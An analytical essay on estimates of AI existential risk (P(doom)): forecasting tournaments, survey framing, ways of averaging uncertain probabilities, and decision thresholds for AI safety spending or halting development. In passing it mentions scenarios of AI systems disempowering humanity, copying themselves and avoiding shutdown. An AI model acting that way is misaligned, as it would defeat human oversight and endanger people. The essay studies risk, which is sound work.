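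The figures also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members often treat AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may be more worried than superforecasters in general. Selection can change a figure a lot. The leaders surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25%, though for a broader outcome.

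The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller, more intensive debate among 22 people. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

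The two groups' views were much closer over a longer period. When the Institute asked about the chance, over the next thousand years, of a set of bad outcomes that included the deaths of half of humanity and a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The groups had also agreed that AI able to outperform humans in nearly all economically important areas would probably arrive by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about when AI becomes dangerous. A P(doom) with no date could make people seem to agree even if their estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

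### Whether events move the figures

The tournament's 38 resolved questions showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
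| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

The experts' better record on AI may not be a good reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Perhaps experts tend to expect quick progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where they were wrong. Experts thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

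Taken together, the results on the 38 questions don't support either side's view of long-run risk. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual forecaster. In 2024 Karger had expected a muddled result, because people who disagreed about the risk had made similar short-run forecasts. He pointed out that slow and explosive growth look much alike in the early stages.

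The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That skill might be a sign of good judgement, which would favour the lower figures, but someone could be good at guessing what others think and still be wrong about AI.

These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show how far the superforecasters' risk figures moved after AI beat their expectations. A separate tournament question gives some idea. Superforecasters raised their probability of AI extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when the Institute told them to suppose that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Even with that very large change in circumstances, their figure stayed below the experts'. The sceptics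 in the 22-person debate said they would go from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 gave it an even chance by 2047. The median probabilities they gave for extinction or disempowerment didn't change, and the means changed by about a percentage point or less. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the risk questions asked in both years had no deadline, and someone can expect a danger sooner without thinking it more likely overall.

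### How much one person's figure drifts

Surveys usually can't show whether a person's estimate is steady, because they don't ask the same person repeatedly. In a 2023 post about his views on "doom", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, usually without any new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

Paul Christiano wrote that his estimate might be 33% one day and 66% another, a change in odds from about 1:2 to 2:1, or roughly a factor of four. Variation that large makes it impossible to distinguish 40% from 50%, but it is small compared with the difference between 1% and 50%. His figure varied about as much with the definition of the outcome. In the same post, he gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful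 AI.

Other people's figures have changed for reasons they could explain, as Liam Robins's did. One tournament participant who had put AI extinction at 22% later said he would put it in the 30s, although he hadn't built a new model. These examples all come from people who had thought hard about AI and chose to publish their figures. Most of the figures are also near the middle of the scale, where large proportional changes are harder to make, since an estimate of 50% can at most double. An estimate of 0.1% might change by a much larger factor, but no one seems to have measured this.

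### Comparisons that survive a change of question

Some comparisons between risks stay about the same even when the estimates change greatly. In the public survey, the median estimates for extinction from AI and for extinction from all causes were both more than 500,000 times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. The AI median was 40% of the all-causes median in percentages and 50% in odds. The public might therefore have a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers but no stable view of how large the danger is.

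AI experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every date, both before and after the debates. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

Even the ranking of threats can depend on the question. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. But they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030. People who give high figures for one threat also tend to give high figures for others, so a high P(doom) may partly express a belief that civilisation is fragile.

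The public's figures don't show even roughly how likely AI extinction is, because their order of magnitude depends on the form of the question. AI researchers' medians stayed between 5% and 10% across four questions and two survey years, and superforecasters as a group stayed below 1% through months of argument. Both results would be more convincing if they had also held up in the odds form, which drastically changed the public's estimates. In 2024 Karger said that the Institute had not yet tried that form on experts or superforecasters. He suspects that giving people examples of rare events would help them, but if the experts' 3% fell even a hundredfold in the odds form, it would be hard to treat either answer as what they really believed.

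## What one number means when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude

Many people who give a P(doom) are unsure of it by a factor of ten or more. When one of them says "10%", she has reduced a wide range to a single figure, and there are several ways to do that.

### Three averages of the same beliefs

Suppose an engineer has to state the chance that a dam will fail in the next year. She doesn't know which of three accounts of the dam is right and considers them equally likely. If the builders followed the plans, the chance is 0.1%. If they used poor concrete, it is 1%. If the rock underneath is cracked, it is 30%.

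She could report 10.4%, the mean of the three figures; 1%, the median (the middle figure); or 1.4%, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product). Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead and converting back to a probability gives 1.6%. Two engineers with the same beliefs could therefore report 1% and 10.4%.

The averages depend on different parts of the range. The cracked-rock case contributes 10 of the mean's 10.4 percentage points. If the engineer cut her lowest figure from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean would hardly move and the median would not change, but the geometric mean would fall a hundredfold, to 0.014%.

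When the range is narrow, it matters little whether you use the mean or the median. If someone gives equal credence to a middle value, a value three times as high and a value three times as low, the mean is 1.4 times the median. If the high and low values differ from the middle one by a factor of ten, the mean is 3.7 times the median, and with a factor of thirty it is over ten times the median.

### The mean as a guide to action and as a report

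The mean is the right figure for deciding whether to insure the dam. An insurer might cover 3,000 dams, 1,000 of each kind, without knowing which are which. In a typical year, 1 of the well-built dams would fail, along with 10 of those with poor concrete and 300 of those on cracked rock, for a total of 311, or 10.4%. At £100 for each failure, the insurer would pay out £31,100, but premiums based on the geometric mean would bring in only about £4,300.

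The mean follows from the engineer's own beliefs, even if she has only one dam and doesn't care about long-run averages. Suppose she buys three policies, each paying £100 if the dam fails and a different account is right. She values them at 3p, 33p and £10, or £10.37 together, and between them they cover every possible failure. If she values a single policy covering every failure at £1.44, using the geometric mean, a trader could sell her the three policies for £10.37 and buy the same cover back for £1.44, so she would lose almost £9 whether or not the dam failed.

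But 10.4% describes her beliefs poorly, because none of her three accounts gives a figure near it. A second engineer, with good records of a different dam, might also say 10.4% and mean that about one such dam in ten fails each year. After ten years without a failure, the second engineer would still say 10.4%, but the first would say about 1%, because a dam on cracked rock would have only a 3% chance of lasting that long. If the first engineer drilled into the rock tomorrow, her figure would become either 30% or about 0.55%. She can use the mean to decide how much to pay for insurance today, but she needs the spread to see that drilling is worth the money.

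### The "Dissolving AI Risk" essay

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if anyone built artificial general intelligence, and said a figure such as 3% would make it change direction. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the pseudonymous health economist Froolow argued for 1.6%, but put more emphasis on the claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

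Froolow's essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and an unsafe system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe. When the survey asked for that probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

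Froolow then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers dominate because one of them shrinks the whole product, and a high answer at a later step can't raise it again. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000 results. Their simple mean was 9.65%.

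Commenters objected mainly to the choice of average. If each result describes a way the world might be, the engineer's reasoning applies and the probability of catastrophe is the mean. The worst 5% of the results contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to it, more than Froolow's headline figure. One commenter showed how the geometric mean can lead to a bad decision. You flip a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with both equally likely, and you win only if both coins land heads. Your chance of winning is 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall, and a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is a good one. The geometric mean of the odds puts the chance at about 9%, so you would wrongly refuse the bet.

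Froolow defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for pooling people's forecasts. This has some support, since the Good Judgment Project's best formula also averaged forecasts on the log-odds scale. But the 5,000 results aren't individual people's forecasts, because each combines answers from up to six people. Mixing answers this way assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6%.

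When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the simple mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%, close to the Future Fund's starting figure, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The geometric mean also depended heavily on a few extreme answers, and dropping the highest and lowest tenth at each step raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. It was also much lower than the 23.2% that the same people gave for the total, which Froolow averaged in the same way. Respondents may have overstated the total, or some may have given too low a probability for a step because they forgot to assume that the earlier steps had happened.

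Another problem with the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3% is that the simulation measures how far 42 people disagree, not the range of risks the world might contain. It is also unclear what "the risk" in a given world would be. Someone who knew everything about the dam might be able to say whether it will fail, and would then put the chance at 0% or 100%. The engineer's 0.1%, 1% and 30% make sense because she can say what each depends on and how to find out. A statement like "there is a 50% chance that the risk is under 3%" needs the same backing.

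Most of this criticism does not affect Froolow's practical advice, which is to spend more on finding out which kind of world we are in, especially whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. The 14 self-described experts differed most from everyone else on this step. They gave such a system a 76% chance of succeeding, compared with 57% across all respondents.

### Ord's factor of three

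In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of several dangers will, within 100 years, cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. He gives 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. In the table's caption, reproduced in Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), he says that readers should treat the estimates as "representing the right order of magnitude" and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

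A commenter on Aird's post noticed that these are almost the same claim. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. That doesn't quite fit the table, because 1 in 30 is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on that scale, about a factor of three from each.

For AI, a factor of three either way gives a range of 3.3% to 30%. Aird joked that this sounded "remarkably un-uncertain" and suspected that even ten years of research might not settle the order of magnitude of such risks. The word "easily" allows for larger errors, but Ord doesn't say how likely they are. The commenter interpreted Ord as predicting how much new information could change his estimate. On that reading, the claim can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. If Ord later changed his AI figure to 0.5%, he would have been wrong about how firm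 the original estimate was, whatever the true risk.

The caption also leaves unclear whether Ord's 10% is the mean or the middle of his range. Equal credence in 3.3%, 10% and 30% has a mean of 14.4%, so if 10% is only the middle, he should act on something like 14%. If he would act on 10%, he must give the upper end of the range less credence than the lower end. The gap between 10% and 14% is small because the range extends only a factor of three either way.

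A factor of three covers errors in the number, but people can also mistake what the number refers to. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that his total of 1 in 6 for all dangers assumes that people will respond to them. If the world mostly kept ignoring them, he would double the figure to about 1 in 3. Aird couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" included the deliberate misuse of AI or a gradual loss of human control.

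Ord gave numbers because he thought it "almost irresponsible" to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or much more. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% came from about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. This breakdown is more useful than the caption to anyone who disagrees, because it shows which estimates would have to change. The total would be 30% if such AI were certain to arrive and the chance of losing control were 30%, or if the chance of arrival stayed at 50% and the chance of losing control were 60%.

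### Four ways to convey a rough estimate

The engineer could describe her beliefs about the dam in any of these ways.

| Form | What she would say | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded number | "About 10%" | A figure to act on that is easy to repeat | How far the figure might move |
| Range | "Between 0.1% and 30%" | The width of her uncertainty | A figure to act on |
| Exact number with its resilience | "10.4%, but drilling would take it to 30% or below 1%" | The figure and how firm it is | Brevity |
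| Set of probabilities | "0.1%, 1% or 30%, and I can't say which is likelier" | Her inability to weigh the accounts | A verdict in many decisions |

An engineer loses little by rounding 10.4% to 10%, since both figures would lead her to the same choices. But readers can't tell from "about 10%" whether the estimate comes from good records or is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

The engineer's range doesn't show how she weighs the values inside it. Someone who puts 89% credence on 0.1%, 10% on 1% and 1% on 30% would report the same range, but his mean is 0.5%, about a twentieth of hers. People seldom explain whether a range contains every value they consider possible or only the most likely ones.

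Lewis proposed the term "resilience" for how little a person expects their probability to change with more thought or evidence. He gives an unrounded 12% for famine in South Sudan and adds that another five hours' work would probably move the figure by six points. A forecaster can check a statement like this by doing the work and seeing how far their estimate moves. Alternatively, they could give a range for what a group of superforecasters would say.

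How resilient an estimate is depends on what kind of new evidence the speaker has in mind. Another hour of thought might not change someone's P(doom) much, but learning of the first AI system able to outwit its developers might change it tenfold.

One commenter objected to Lewis's proposal by imagining a conversation with a man in a pub. If she tells him there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, he will assume she is an expert, because nobody else could be so precise. He might even trust her over someone who knows the country well but says "about 10%". Another commenter pointed out that Lewis recommends adding the rider, which should correct this impression. Lewis suggested saying "roughly 12%", since if listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, it may as well be the more accurate one. He accepted that "roughly 10%" is sometimes clearer.

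The objection seems stronger for P(doom) than for famine. Lewis's caveat would work in a report or a careful conversation, but journalists who quote an AI researcher usually repeat the number and drop the caveat. However, the commenter who gave the pub example accepted that the digits should stay in calculations, where no listener can misread them.

Philosophers call a set of probabilities with no single best value imprecise probability. It suits an engineer who can't say that the three accounts are equally likely. Critics object using a pair of bets. In the first, she wins £90 if the dam fails and loses £10 if it doesn't. In the second, she loses £85 if it fails and wins £15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her £5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking above 10% and the second below 15%. But with a set running from 0.1% to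 30%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so she may refuse both and give up the certain £5. She can avoid this by considering the bets together, but real choices often come one at a time.

A decision-maker could instead judge each option by its worst result across a set of probabilities. The most pessimistic estimate would then usually determine the decision, and anyone who could get a higher one into the set could change it. The set also needs limits, and stopping at 30% rather than 40% is no easier to justify than a single best guess.

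### Numbers and national-security officials

Critics of numerical estimates often warn that they make guesswork look rigorous and push leaders into rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national-security officials, mostly US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. (Friedman and Zeckhauser also worked on the later study of rounding in the Good Judgment tournaments.)

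In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some saw the chances in words and others saw them as percentages, with 65% replacing "likely" and 35% replacing "unlikely". They rated their support for the action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

Percentages lowered online participants' support for acting by an average of 0.45 points. The evidence from officials is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main group of 208, support fell by only 0.10 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In a second group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage proposal, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

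This caution may have come from the wording. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16% on average. An officer told that the raid is "unlikely" to harm civilians may picture a much smaller risk than one told 35%. If so, the percentages corrected a misunderstanding rather than making the officials more careful in general. Participants who saw percentages were not more confident in their choices by a statistically significant margin.

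The second experiment asked people to make estimates themselves, on 35 questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven official probability phrases. The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale to compare Brier scores. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than officials who used phrases, and the gap among online participants was 11%. Another way of converting the phrases cut the gaps to 6% and 4%.

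Participants who used percentages did worse because they were overconfident. The officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50% with numbers and 19 points with phrases. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the loss, and those who scored better than the median were about equally accurate in both formats. Similarly, in the tournament, replacing ordinary forecasters' very low figures with 7% often improved them. The researchers suspect that training would remove most of the problem, but they did not test this.

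Both experiments compared numbers with words, and the percentages in the proposals were all multiples of five, so neither experiment settles the argument about 12.4%. The proposals also did not ask officials to weigh a 1% risk against a 10% risk. The second experiment gives the clearest warning for P(doom), because people with no practice at estimating may, when asked for a percentage, give a more extreme figure than their knowledge supports.

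## When 1%, 10% and 50% call for different policies

Two people whose estimates of P(doom) differ fiftyfold can still want the same policy if both estimates fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice switches from one option to another. Doctors have had a method for finding such thresholds since the 1970s, and it applies to AI policy with small changes.

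### Finding the threshold

Suppose a doctor suspects a deadly infection but can't test for it. For every 100 infected patients treated, a drug saves 20 who would otherwise die. For every 100 uninfected patients treated, its side effects kill one. If the chance of infection is p, treating 100 such patients saves 20p lives and kills 1 − p patients on average. These numbers are equal when p is 1/21, or about 5%, so she should treat above 5% but not below it.

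The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning in 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines their "therapeutic threshold" as the probability at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating when no further tests are available. It is lower for a very sick patient, because withholding treatment would cost that patient more. *The threshold model revisited* gives the general version, which compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. If B is what treatment gains a patient who has the disease and H is the harm it does to one who doesn't, the threshold is

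p = H / (H + B).

A policy against AI catastrophe fits the same formula. It costs C whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the policy would prevent it in a fraction f of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Then H is C, B is f·L − C, and the threshold becomes

p = C / (f·L).

Two estimates lead to different choices only if the threshold for adopting a policy lies between them. If the threshold is 5%, people who say 10% and 50% should both adopt the policy, and someone who says 1% should reject it.

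The same applies to one person's uncertainty. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended their method to cover testing. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains, a doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", treats without testing if it is above a "treatment threshold", and tests if it is in between, because the result could change what she does. Someone whose plausible range for P(doom) runs from 10% to 50% gains nothing from narrowing it if the policy's threshold is 5%. If her range runs from 1% to 10%, more study could change her decision. If she has to choose now, she should compare the threshold with the mean of her range, as the engineer did when insuring her dam.

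### An example with American lives

To use the formula, we need a figure for L. US agencies already put a money value on preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (US Department of Transportation, 2021; web page updated 2026) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

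For 330 million Americans, that makes L about $4,700 trillion. US GDP is about $31 trillion a year (Gilson 2026, a profile of the Stanford economist Charles Jones), so L is roughly 150 years of national output. The table gives the P(doom) above which a policy is worth its cost, for three sizes of policy and three values of f.

| Cost of the policy | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% of the risk |
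|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% |
| $31 trillion (a year's GDP) | 6.6% | 66% | Never |

If each of the three policies removes a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree only about the policy that costs a year's GDP. People who say 10% and 50% agree about all three, and would disagree only about a policy that cost between about $47 trillion and $234 trillion, or one and a half to seven and a half years of GDP.

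The bottom row is the least reliable. Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If we apply that value to a 1% risk, each American should be willing to pay $142,000 to remove it, but GDP per person is only about $86,000. People can't give up more than they have, and each dollar gets harder to part with as they give up more, so the true thresholds for very expensive policies are higher than the table's. But the example also leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born, which makes all the thresholds too high.

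### The fraction of the risk a policy removes

The other two columns show how much the decision depends on f. A $1 trillion programme that removes 10% of the risk is worth its cost to anyone whose estimate is 1% or higher. If it removes 1% of the risk, it is worth its cost to someone at 10% but not to someone at 1%. If it removes 0.1%, it is worth its cost only to someone at 50%.

Nobody has a good estimate of f, the fraction of the risk a policy removes, because there has been no AI catastrophe and so nobody can compare how often one happens with and without the policy. The formula depends only on p multiplied by f, the number of percentage points the policy takes off the risk. A $1 trillion programme breaks even if it takes off 0.021 points, whether the risk started at 1% or 50%. Gowers's estimate of the lives that mathematicians might save had the same feature.

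A person's estimate of the risk may also be connected to how much of it she thinks research could remove. Someone might say 50% because she thinks nobody has any idea how to control a very capable AI system. She may then expect extra research money to remove only 1% of that risk, or half a percentage point. Someone who says 10% and thinks research could remove a tenth of the risk expects a reduction of one percentage point. The less worried person should be willing to spend twice as much on research, while the more worried one may prefer to stop AI development altogether.

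If only one company stopped, f would be small. Jones describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Each company reasons that its rivals will carry on regardless, so its own pause would remove little of the risk. An agreement that covered all of them would have a much larger f.

The p in the formula also has to be the risk without the policy, which isn't always what people report. Ord's 1 in 6 for all dangers already assumed that people would respond to them. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, pointed out that we can easily leave human action out of an estimate for asteroids but not for AI, because companies make AI systems more controllable as part of making them useful. So there is no clear case of "no mitigation", which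 is a good reason not to put a published P(doom) straight into the formula. But a government choosing between current policy and a stricter one needs to know only how much the risk would differ between them, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

### What governments should pay

Catastrophes could also prevent enormous numbers of future people from existing, and some writers use this to argue for almost unlimited spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set that argument aside. They think democratic governments couldn't act on it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Instead, they apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis and value only the lives of present-day Americans and their near successors.

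They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, and get a total risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They then propose a decade of measures costing less than $400 billion and assume these would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume the whole benefit arrives ten years later and discount it by 7% a year, the highest rate US regulators use. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost of the measures.

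Shulman and Thornley write that their estimates don't need to be accurate and that it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." How low depends on their other assumptions. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points from 1.85% removes about 5% of it. If the package always removed that fraction, it would break even at a risk of about 1.1% per decade, or 11% per century, which is not a low value. But they consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost, and the package would break even at a risk of about 0.9% per century. These break-even points follow from the numbers in their chapter but don't appear in it. A 1% risk per century is therefore just enough to justify the package under the more realistic assumptions, while even a 10% risk falls slightly short under the cautious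 ones.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money is for pandemics. They estimate that the AI portion, for safety research and governance, would cost up to $10 billion over the decade. Even under the cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1%, the spending has to remove only about 0.15% of that risk to break even.

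Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a person who divides income each year between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

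| Risk with no spending | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

According to Jones's approximate formula, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of around 0.3%. Above that, the best amount to spend rises quickly and then more slowly, because each further dollar removes less risk and costs more in lost consumption. The best amount is zero at a risk of 0.1%, almost a sixth of the economy at 1%, and about 50% more than that at 2%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

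His results are just as sensitive to how well spending works. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best share would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. If it could remove at most a tenth, the best choice would be to spend nothing, even at a 1% risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the other uncertain inputs varied too. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best share was zero in 13% of the runs.

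The 8.1% is the average of what a government should spend in each simulated world if it knew which world it was in. A government that doesn't know has to choose one amount for all of them, and the best single amount may not equal that average. Still, the model supports the claim that a 1% risk justifies far more spending than anyone now proposes, if money can buy safety at roughly the rate Jones assumes. He chose that rate for illustration, with no data on what safety spending achieves.

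### Whether to stop or continue

The main drawback of halting AI is that people would miss its benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats the choice as a gamble in which AI might kill everyone but would make people much richer if they survive.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about six times a year's consumption. At a risk of 1% a year the ratio is 10, so people should continue, but at 2% it is 5, so they should stop at once. The decision changes at about 1.7% a year. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", but they show that doubling the risk can reverse the decision in this model.

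How long people should keep using AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. At 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much people consume. With risk aversion of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a total risk of 4%.

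His fuller model is closer to the usual meaning of P(doom), because the risk comes all at once when people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case. "Unlimited wealth" means AI makes consumption infinite immediately. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
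|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3 and no gain in lifespan, someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% should go ahead with AI, while people who put it at 10% or 50% should refuse. If AI also lengthens lives, the person at 10% should go ahead too. With risk aversion near 1, even a 50% risk can be acceptable. The differences between 1%, 10% and 50% therefore matter a great deal here, but so does the assumption about whether AI lengthens lives, which is separate from how dangerous AI is.

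Longer lives have such a large effect because they are a benefit of the same kind as the loss. Extra wealth is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, while extra years of life keep their value. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. If Jones discounts the future much less, that risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% with unlimited wealth and risk aversion of 3. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because many future people would benefit from the longer lives.

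I expect few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction on these grounds, whatever their P(doom). Jones points to one reason: his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is worse. The model also allows only adoption or refusal, though Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. For example, with risk aversion of 2 and no gain in lifespan, someone who estimates the risk at 10% could wait until their estimate fell below 4.9%. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause and allows the economy to grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

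The model's answer also depends on income. The value of a year of life rises with income, so a poor person should accept more risk than a rich one for the same growth. The same P(doom) could therefore favour stopping in California and continuing in a country where most people are poor.

### How much the exact figure matters

Jones thinks the public argument gives too much weight to whether P(doom) is very high. He told Gilson that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk to want action, and that even a 1% risk justifies steps that are "economically large and meaningful." His spending model supports this claim for spending, but in his model of halting AI, a one-time risk of 1% is low enough to justify continuing in every case in the table.

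People who defend high figures often argue as if 10% and 50% called for the same response. Hinton's remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing applies equally to a 50% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust all these numbers, agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would be enough to make AI a top priority for society. The formula supports that view for research, monitoring and security unless f is very small. It doesn't support a long halt to AI at 10%, since the threshold in some of Jones's cases is close to 30%.

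Narayanan and Kapoor say that the effect of believing the risk is 1% when it is really 0.01% depends on how policymakers use the number. Most people think of both as "very small", so experts' vague fears become precise-looking figures that officials then read as vague fears again. But in a cost-benefit analysis, a $1 trillion programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth almost five times its cost at 1% and about a twentieth of its cost at 0.01%.

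With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify spending far more on safety or stopping AI development. Critics of these estimates think it would be very unwise to do either based on a guess. They compare the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that we should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the reward might be infinite. Similarly, if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, then any probability above zero makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

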